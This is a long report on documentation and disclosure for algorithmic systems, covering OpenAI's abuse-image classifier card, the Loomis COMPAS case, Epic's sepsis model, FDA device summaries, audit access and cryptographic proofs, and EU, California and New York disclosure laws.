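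The model card that OpenAI (2026) released with its flagship model has sections on the training data, intended uses, known limitations and performance by demographic group. It also has a section on how the company selected the version it launched, a kind of design rationale that model cards usually omit.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, its new classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Where the old tool flagged 1,000 images, the new one would flag 520, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct. The share of correct flags could rise from 5 to 10 percent or from 40 to 80, and the difference matters greatly to the people who have to look at the images.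 In a trial at fal, an outside company and early partner, reviewers confirmed that 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags were new abuse material.

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcome the card in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, is a co-author. They explain that platforms have depended on a few classifiers whose makers published no model cards. A platform that doesn't know a classifier's error rates can't sensibly decide how suspicious an image must be before the system flags it, or when a person should check. Without model cards, researchers and funders also don't know which weaknesses to work on, and nobody can tell whether one classifier is better than another.

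The most important disclosure is that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups in the card. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is much more likely to go undetected.

A platform that knows this can lower the threshold or send more borderline images to human reviewers, although both options mean more false alarms. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with making the gap visible and expect it to investigate the cause. Other classifiers may be just as uneven or worse, but their makers have published nothing comparable. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that hiding a risk doesn't remove it, in response to the common worry that admitting such a fault invites criticism or lawsuits. They also cite research in which greater transparency reduced racial bias in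 other kinds of image recognition.

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) also praises the release, but ROOST is a launch partner whose free review software works with the classifier.

The results are hard for outsiders to check because possessing the test images is a crime in most countries, so OpenAI can't publish them. It trained and evaluated the classifier with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American nonprofit that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. The center is one of the few organizations that might be able to repeat the tests. Organizations with access to the classifier can count how many of its flags are correct on their own platforms, as fal did, but they can't easily count the images it missed.

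A classifier is much easier to document than a chatbot, because it has one task and every answer is either right or wrong. But companies also run classifiers alongside their flagship models, including the monitor that checks images in ChatGPT. A company could report the share of harmful requests each classifier lets through and the share of harmless ones it blocks, with separate figures for different languages and groups of people.

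## Trade secrecy and outside checks in systems that judge people

OpenAI published error rates for its abuse-image classifier without explaining how to build one. Some companies that score defendants, patients or borrowers have disclosed much less, and they defend this by pointing to their trade secrets. The argument for secrecy has three premises:

- Documenting a model reveals methods that its owner paid to develop.
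- If rivals could copy those methods, companies would invest less in developing them.
- The public gains more from that investment than it would from the documentation.

The first premise is true of only some of what a model card might contain. A logistic regression, for example, adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, so a company that publishes the weights has given away the whole model. The reasons for choosing particular inputs or training data could also help a rival, which makes secrecy a serious objection to publishing a full design rationale. But as Cofone and Strandburg pointed out, error rates give away no such secrets, and the same is true of known limits and most mitigations. (Fraud filters are an exception, because criminals who knew exactly what a filter looks for could avoid it.)

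A company may still lose money by publishing a bad error rate, but the loss would come from customers leaving, whereas the second premise is about copying. If buyers could compare error rates, companies would have more reason to invest in accuracy.

The third premise depends on how much better the secret system is than one anybody could build. COMPAS, the risk score used in US courts, may be hardly any better. A concurring opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) cites a study in which a model with four inputs (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. Rudin's three rules also did about as well. If these results are right, secrecy protected a company's income without giving the public better predictions.

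There is little evidence on how often secrecy is the real reason for gaps in documentation. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* scored three medical AI tools at 59 to 67 percent for transparency. It names business constraints as a major obstacle but calls its evidence anecdotal.

### The Loomis case

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The presentence report included COMPAS scores, which rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales: pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

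Loomis appealed. He argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the accuracy of COMPAS, because its developer, Northpointe, kept secret how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It noted that his COMPAS report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and that he could have corrected any wrong answers.

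This partly deals with the problem of typos in COMPAS surveys, since a defendant can spot a wrong number of arrests. But he can't find out whether the correct number would change his score, so he will struggle to convince a judge that the mistake matters.

The secrecy also left the justices unsure how COMPAS uses gender. Loomis thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same gender. The court decided that using gender makes the scores more accurate, without finding out who was right. Northpointe could have settled the question with one sentence in a model card explaining how COMPAS uses gender.

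Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked lawyers for both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it over her dissent. She acknowledged that the company had an obvious financial interest, but the court could have allowed for that.

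#### The warnings the court required

The court did set conditions. A judge may not use COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must state these limits and also warn the judge that:

- the developer has used trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores;
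- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet checked it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- the developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

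These warnings are very close to the caveats section of a model card, and like those caveats, some are more useful than others. A defense lawyer can use the fourth to argue that the score may not fit Wisconsin, and the fifth gives a judge a clear reason to disregard the score when setting the length of a sentence. The warning about minority offenders is much less helpful, because a judge with a Black defendant learns that the score may be too high but not how often this happens or by how much.

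The opinion contains a better warning that the court left off its list. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections tells its staff that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision before will score medium or high for risk of violence, even with no violent offenses. A judge could compare that description with the defendant's file in a minute.

Loomis's sentencing suggests that warnings may have little effect. His report already stated that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still told the judge that the scores were factors in the appropriate sentence, and the judge cited them. Although the judge had never seen the new warnings, the Supreme Court upheld the sentence because he said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS, a claim Loomis had no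 practical way to disprove.

Abrahamson wanted to go further and require any judge who considers a risk score to explain its strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. An appeals court could then see whether the judge had understood the warnings, and a defendant could challenge a bad explanation.

#### Accuracy studies that did not need the formula

The opinion also lists several evaluations of COMPAS. A New York study found its accuracy satisfactory, at 71 percent. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. California's 2010 follow-up found that the general scale met the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS ratings in Broward County, Florida, found that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher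 risk. Northpointe disputes this finding.

Researchers need people's scores and later arrests for studies like these, but not the formula. Northpointe could therefore have published the same kinds of figures without revealing its formula. Wisconsin could also have produced them for its own population, because it had used COMPAS statewide since 2012.

### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals are better able than defendants to check a secret score because they hold the patient records. Their experience with Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, shows how much a developer's accuracy figure can differ from the accuracy its customers get.

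In 2018, Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is a leading cause of death in hospitals. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

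In 2021, a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published the best-known outside test, which found an AUROC of only 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

Epic's figure may have been correct for the sites it tested. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the gap. The first model used antibiotics as a predictor, Epic compared the model's predictions with nonclinical labels for who had sepsis, and the model may not have worked as well at other hospitals. Doctors who know that antibiotics affect the score can see that some alerts may come after a colleague has suspected an infection. Epic could have warned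 them about this without revealing any of the model's weights.

#### What Epic's model briefs left out

Epic gives customers a model brief for each model, which serves much the same purpose as a model card. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) examined the briefs for 12 widely used Epic models, including the sepsis model, as they stood in March 2021. They merged 15 reporting guidelines, including the original model card proposal, into a list of 220 items. Four reviewers checked each brief against the list, and a fifth person settled their disagreements.

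The briefs covered a median of 39 percent of the items that applied to them, ranging from 31 to 47 percent. All 12 described the data and the intended use and gave an AUROC. None gave a confidence interval or any other measure of uncertainty for the model's performance, although ten of the 15 guidelines call for one.

Fewer than a tenth of the briefs covered each of several other items, including the amount of missing data, errors in combinations of subgroups, warnings about when to stop using the model, and the model's coefficients or most predictive features. Of all these omissions, only the coefficients and predictive features look like trade secrets. A confidence interval wouldn't have helped a rival build the model.

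The 39 percent figure makes the briefs look somewhat worse than they were, because a short document can't reasonably be expected to cover 220 items, 77 of which appear in only one guideline. The reviewers also agreed with each other only 76 percent of the time.

#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new sepsis model that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment.

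| Sepsis model | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (2018) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 (three studies combined) |
| Version 2 (2022) | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 (four health systems) |

The new model beat the old one at every site, and Epic's figure now agrees fairly well with the outside results, so the old complaint that Epic overstates the model's accuracy no longer holds for the current version. But as of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic as the source for the company's new figure.

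The AUROC also leaves out much of what a hospital needs to know. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The threshold ranged from a score of 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's setting.

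The figures also exclude some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. The Michigan analysis left out 30 percent of visits with sepsis for this reason, and a nurse who relies on the alerts should know about this exclusion.

The result also depends on whether researchers judge each hospital visit as a whole or every prediction made during the stay. At Michigan, the AUROC was 0.82 for whole visits and 0.72 for individual predictions. The higher figure comes from the method many researchers use, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A model card with only one of these numbers would be accurate but could still mislead a hospital.

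*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites survey data in which 47.4 percent of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their AI tools. A proposed documentation format called *SMART* would at least make a missing check visible, because it puts the developer's claimed figures next to independently evaluated ones. In its example card, the claimed AUROC is 0.78 and the evaluated result is marked as pending. For Epic's first model, the card would eventually have shown a claimed AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 and an evaluated one of 0.65.

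### Public summaries of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before companies can sell them. The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries on October 15, 2026, including some repeat clearances of the same product, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. For most devices, the FDA's website has a summary of the evidence.

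Lui and Wang (2026) explain in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that legal and confidentiality constraints keep part of a manufacturer's FDA submission out of the public summary. When a summary has no results for women or for Black patients, doctors have no way to tell whether the company never tested for differences or did test and the results stayed in the FDA's file.

The most recent large counts found little public evidence that companies had tested their devices on patients in advance. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to read 1,227 summaries. About 10 percent described a prospective study, which collects new cases after the study begins rather than using old records, and this share hardly changed over the years. The share that mentioned testing at several sites rose from about 20 to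 over 50 percent. The model's answers matched human readings at least 82 percent of the time.

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals as well as the summaries. HealthDay reports that they could link only 2.5 percent of the devices to a registered prospective trial and 0.9 percent to a peer-reviewed publication. Three studies measured results that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions.

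The 2.5 percent is lower than Li's 10 percent partly because a study can be prospective without appearing in a public register. Neither count includes studies that nobody outside the company has seen. Some devices also don't need a trial with deaths as the outcome. For software that measures the size of an organ on a scan, a comparison with expert measurements may be enough.

Information on who took part in the tests is also scarce. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a review of 692 devices cleared up to 2023, in which 77.9 percent of the summaries gave no demographic data and only 3.6 percent reported race or ethnicity.

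Companies' own publications don't reliably supply the missing information. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products at between 6.4 and 60.9 percent. The documentation specified inputs and outputs for all 14 products but disclosed where the training data came from for only five. The four products with no scientific publications scored lowest.

Lui and Wang propose that manufacturers could protect confidential information by grouping figures, giving ranges and leaving out proprietary details, as long as doctors still get what they need to use the device safely. For instance, a company could disclose that between 5 and 10 percent of its test patients were Black without naming the hospitals that supplied the scans. It would be hard to argue that a competitor could profit from such a disclosure.

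### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In the European Union, a company that claims a trade secret may have to let a judge or regulator examine it. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes the case that established this. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

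The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK only limited explanations and invoked trade secrecy. Inventa notes that Austrian law partly supported the company because it generally restricted access that could endanger trade secrets. An Austrian court found that the company had violated the GDPR. When CK tried to enforce that decision, another court asked the EU's Court of Justice what information the company had to give her.

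In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The company does not have to disclose the algorithm, and a complex formula would not satisfy the duty because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which would be a counterfactual explanation like Rudin's example of the $1,000 of debt.

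This reading removes most of the conflict with trade secrecy, because CK mostly needs different information from what a rival would want. Some conflict remains because even a plain explanation may reveal which data the company relies on. If it does, as Arthur Cox (2025) explains, the company must give the supposed secret to a court or supervisory authority. That body then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. CK could still lose, but the company can no longer decide the matter alone, and a national law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

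The GDPR doesn't govern criminal sentencing, but a similar procedure would have suited Loomis's case. A judge could have looked at COMPAS's formula in private, found out how it uses gender and told both sides, without publishing the weights.

The procedure works only if the court or authority can understand what it receives, and many will need outside experts. A person like CK can't tell whether the explanation she gets is true, but an authority could test it. If Dun & Bradstreet told her that two old unpaid bills had caused the refusal, the authority could have the company remove them from her file and run the assessment again.

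### What outsiders can test with and without deeper access

The test with the unpaid bills only requires someone to enter cases and see the outputs, which auditors call black-box access. With it, auditors can measure error rates on their own cases, compare groups, and check whether changing one fact changes the result. Loomis's lawyers could have used such access to enter his file twice, once as a man and once as a woman. They would have learned how much gender affected his score, but not whether COMPAS counted it as a risk factor or used it to choose the comparison group.

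Queries are much worse at finding rare failures. If an auditor tries 3,000 random cases and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, because the upper limit with 95 percent confidence is roughly three divided by the number of cases. If a state applies the score to 50,000 people a year, that rate could mean 50 serious mistakes a year that the audit missed.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need two further kinds of access:

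- With white-box access, auditors can examine the weights and internal calculations. They can then work out which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure instead of guessing, and they can retrain the model to see whether a dangerous ability was only hidden.
- With what the paper calls outside-the-box access, auditors can see the training data, code, internal test results and other records of how the developers built the system.

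In the Epic case, the Michigan team needed only scores and patient records to measure the first model's poor accuracy. To explain that poor accuracy, researchers also had to know what went into the model and how Epic had defined sepsis in its own tests. Querying a model also can't verify most of what a model card says about training data, rejected alternatives or mitigations during development.

White-box access matters most for large neural networks, which have an enormous number of possible inputs. A good set of queries may reveal nearly everything about a small scoring formula. If a logistic regression has 80 inputs and returns exact probabilities, 81 well-chosen queries are enough to calculate all 80 weights and the constant, because each answer gives one linear equation in those 81 unknowns.

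Unlimited queries can therefore expose a trade secret too. An owner can reduce this risk by limiting the number of queries or by rounding the scores, as COMPAS does with its scale from one to ten. Contracts can also bind auditors to secrecy. Casper and colleagues recommend similar protections for deeper access, including secure facilities where auditors can work on a model without taking a copy away. Financial auditors already see confidential records under a legal duty of secrecy, so having a trade secret is not enough reason for a company to refuse access to everyone.

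### Proving a figure without revealing the model

Even when auditors get access, a company could show them one model and use another on the public. Cryptography can rule this out for some claims. Suppose a credit agency states in its model card that it wrongly rejects 4 percent of the people who would have paid. It could prove this in four steps:

1. The agency publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights and a secret random number. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, and the agency can't later substitute a different model that matches it.
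2. An auditor supplies test cases that the agency has not seen before.
3. The agency runs the model on them and produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical certificate that the committed model made exactly this share of errors, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.
4. Anyone can check the proof against the published string.

The agency could also attach a proof to each later decision, so that CK would know that the model described in the card had produced her score. Producing the proof takes far more computing power than producing the score, which is practical for a small scoring model but still a serious obstacle for a large language model.

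Hardware attestation takes less computation and can work for much larger models. The agency runs the model in a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't normally look into. The processor then signs a record of the model, the test program and the result. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into such protected areas.

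Neither method makes a bad test informative. Epic could have proved that its first sepsis model reached 0.83 at one of its own test sites, and the model would still have done badly in Michigan. Proof of a calculation also can't establish whether the data were right, for example whether Loomis had 12 earlier arrests or whether doctors had correctly diagnosed the patients in the test.

It therefore matters a great deal who chooses the test cases. Before signing a contract, a hospital could have the vendor's model run on its own past records in protected hardware. Both would learn the model's error rate at that hospital without the vendor seeing the patient records or the hospital seeing the model's weights.

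## What the law requires developers to write and who may read it

A hospital can insist on a test of an AI system before signing a contract, but patients and loan applicants have no contract to negotiate. They depend on what the law requires developers to document and who may read it.

Under most of the laws in force in December 2026, the public learns little about how developers handle ethical issues. Some laws make developers publish documents about other subjects, such as training data or catastrophes. Others cover bias but let developers share what they know with only customers or regulators. The EU's duties for what it calls high-risk systems are the most detailed, but they don't start until December 2027.

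### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first covers systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The second covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices. A model's size doesn't matter, so a small credit-scoring model can be high-risk.

Developers of these systems have to write two documents. One is a technical file for regulators. Under the European Commission's *Article 11* (its online edition of the Act has a page for each article), developers must finish the file before they sell the system and then keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the file must contain, including:

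- how accurate the system is for particular groups of people, how the developer measured possible discrimination, and the signed and dated test reports;
- foreseeable unintended outcomes, the sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a detailed description of how the developer manages those risks;
- the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made," what the system optimizes for, and any trade-offs in the technical solutions the developer chose to comply with the Act.

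The last item legally requires developers to explain their design choices. The bank that refused a car loan would have to explain its 8 percent limit and its decision to leave out postal codes. But the list doesn't include rejected alternatives, so the bank could justify its neural network without reporting how well a points table had performed.

The other document is the instructions for use, which the European Commission's *Article 13* requires developers to give customers. Developers must describe any known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They have to report results for particular groups only "when appropriate," and the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable." A developer who wants to hide a gap in results between men and women could argue that reporting them separately is not appropriate. That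 argument would be weak if the gap amounted to discrimination, because discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, which developers must describe.

Customers may learn less about mitigation. The instructions must cover human oversight, such as when a person should check an output, but the list has no item for what the developer did to reduce a bias. A bank might read that a model makes more mistakes about women without learning that the developer had tried and failed to fix this.

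The public will also be able to read some of these instructions, because developers of most systems in the first group have to enter them in a public EU database. The exceptions include systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, so the database would probably not contain the instructions for a tool like COMPAS.

According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, people affected by a decision based on a system in the first group also have a right to an explanation of that decision. They probably can't use this right until December 2027, when the rules classifying those systems as high-risk begin to apply.

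### The changes of July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed all these duties. The start date for sensitive uses moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products is now August 2, 2028. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance.

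Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their developers significantly change the design. If a system is meant for public authorities, however, its developer must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that starts selling a credit-scoring model to banks in November 2027, for example, can keep selling identical copies for years without writing a technical file. The exemption gives developers a reason to avoid redesigning old models, which can stay in use for years, as Epic's first sepsis model did.

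The omnibus also removed the requirement that developers publish their reasons for deciding that a system meant for a sensitive use is not high-risk. Under the 2024 text, a developer that decided such a system posed no significant risk had to put a short summary of its grounds in the public database. Developers must still write down the assessment, but they only have to show it to an authority that asks.

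Another change helps companies that turn somebody else's system into a high-risk one. The original developer must now tell them about "known limitations and failure modes" and give them enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies. But the developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many developers will probably do so in their terms of use.

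Smaller companies may fill in a simplified version of the technical file, on a form that the Commission must design. This could produce better documents if the form keeps the questions about reasons and trade-offs, since a small company is more likely to complete a short form with care.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

Different duties apply to general-purpose models, such as large language models. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a copyright policy and three documents, each for a different reader.

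| Document | Reader | Content on bias, mitigation and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Test results, methods for detecting bias in the data, reasons for design choices |
| Information for downstream developers | Companies that build on the model | Capabilities and limitations, with no separate item for any of the three |
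| Summary of training content | The public | None required |

Developers must give reasons only in the regulators' version. *Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires them to describe their "methods to detect identifiable biases" in the training data, so they must explain how they looked for bias but not necessarily what they found. Developers of the most powerful models must add detailed evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

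The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists mostly technical facts that downstream developers must be given, including the acceptable use policy, the license, the architecture and the number of parameters. Several large companies keep the architecture and the number of parameters from the public, so downstream developers gain by receiving them. The list does not include a model's biases or the measures against them. To learn about these, downstream developers have to rely on the general duty to give them a good understanding of the model's limitations, which is subject to trade secret protection.

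Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license don't have to write either of the first two documents, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They must instead publish the weights and information on the architecture and usage. This is a reasonable substitute for documenting the architecture, which anyone can then inspect, but a poor one for documenting bias, because the weights don't show whether the developer ever tested for it.

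#### The Code of Practice

A company can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Its transparency chapter has a Model Documentation Form that puts all the required information in one place and marks who may receive each item: the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. The form is much easier to work from than the annexes, and companies that use it will at least answer the same questions.

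The code's safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, comes closest to requiring companies to explain a release. A company that signs the code must send the AI Office a report on each of these models, explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce those risks.

Following the code is voluntary. Companies that don't follow it have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

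### What regulators may see and do

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the Act's general approach as giving sensitive information to narrower audiences, who must keep it confidential. This is much like the procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, authorities will be able to see all the documentation and the training and test data for high-risk systems. They can also see the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other checks have failed or been exhausted. An authority could therefore run its own tests on the developer's data to investigate a bias that a bank's customers can't investigate.

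*Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other information they obtain, to request only the data they strictly need, and to delete it once they no longer need it. If police or immigration authorities developed a system themselves, the technical file stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it.

This confidentiality answers the main commercial objection to a full technical file, because rivals never see the file. But Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that developers can obstruct the duties to inform customers and provide human oversight by claiming that basic functions are proprietary. Developers would find it hard to defend such a claim about error rates.

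The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The duties took effect a year earlier, but Article 113 delayed the Commission's power to fine developers. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request a model's documentation and run its own evaluations, so a company that wrote an empty technical file risks a fine as well as a bad score in a transparency index.

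The omnibus gave the AI Office similar powers over AI systems when the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, with some exceptions. When the office fines a company over such a system, it must publish the company's name, the penalty and the main content of the decision. If a fault was described only in confidential documents, the public may first learn of it from this publication.

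### Labels and safeguards

Other EU duties that started in 2026, including those described as transparency rules, have little to do with model cards. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls transparency the main new compliance focus for August 2, 2026, referring to the rules on informing users and marking content that AI has generated or altered. A company could label every image its model produces without publishing anything about whom the model harms.

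Since December 2, 2026, the EU has also banned companies from offering an image generator that foreseeably produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. These could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output.

This duty requires companies to mitigate a risk, which is much stronger than requiring them to write about it. But they don't have to publish the safeguards or their failure rates, so Midjourney and the developers of other generators without a model card could comply without writing one. Outsiders would still have to test the generators themselves or wait for a regulator to act.

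### Frontier models in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies to publish information about risk and mitigation, which the AI Act does not.

The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Whenever they release such a model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and any role outside evaluators played. Developers can put all of this in a system card. The larger developers must also publish a general framework that explains how they set risk thresholds, choose mitigations, and use both in deciding whether to release a model.

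That framework is a form of design rationale. But a catastrophic risk means, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The harm must also arise in certain ways, such as through help with a biological weapon. The risk that a model makes more mistakes about women than about men would not qualify, however many women it affected.

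Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Each violation of the law can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed version requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. These requirements are due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

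### California's training-data law and the xAI suit

California's other law, AB 2013, covers many more models. It applies to generative AI that is publicly available to Californians, whatever the size of the model or the company. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers to post a summary of their training data. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the summary includes the data's sources, when the developer collected the data, whether it paid for them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information.

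The summary doesn't have to mention bias or any other risk. Developers must give a little of their reasoning by explaining how the data serve the system's purpose and what they meant to achieve by cleaning or changing the data. A developer who removed racist text to reduce bias would have to disclose that goal, but not whether the removal reduced bias.

xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public," as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports xAI's view that the law gives competitors a roadmap. The assembly member behind the law, Jacqui Irwin, had said it would let consumers compare competing systems.

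On March 5, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that he found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that xAI had to show that the particular information it would disclose was a trade secret, and that the judge found its claim too abstract.

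This seems right, though limited. A list of data sources might help a rival, but a company that claims this should be able to name the source and explain how it would help, if necessary in documents that only the judge sees. xAI has one reasonable complaint, that AB 2013 lacks a redaction clause like the one in SB 53. Adding one would address much of its objection and leave the rest of the summary public.

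xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Until it rules otherwise, xAI has to comply.

### Predictive tools in American health records

The US Department of Health and Human Services set disclosure rules for health record software in its HTI-1 regulation. Since January 1, 2025, companies whose software is federally certified have had to let users see 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply with it. These include known risks and limitations, uses to avoid, results of outside tests, and the developer's approach to reducing bias.

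In effect, the department made model cards compulsory for tools like Epic's sepsis model. The hospital reads the card and can respond by changing an alert threshold or choosing another tool. Patients have no right under the rule to see the attributes. Some attributes may also be blank if nobody has done the work, but a blank under outside testing is still important information for a doctor.

In December 2025, the department proposed removing the source attributes as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. The duty remains unless a final rule removes it. If one does, hospitals will have only what companies choose to put in their own documents, such as Epic's incomplete model briefs.

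### The White House accord

AI companies have also made voluntary commitments to the US government. On September 29, 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

Auditors could compare a system card with the company's own records, which no reader of the card can do. How much they add will depend on what companies let them see and whether anyone else can read their findings. The accord provides no statutory penalty for a company that hires an auditor and then ignores it.

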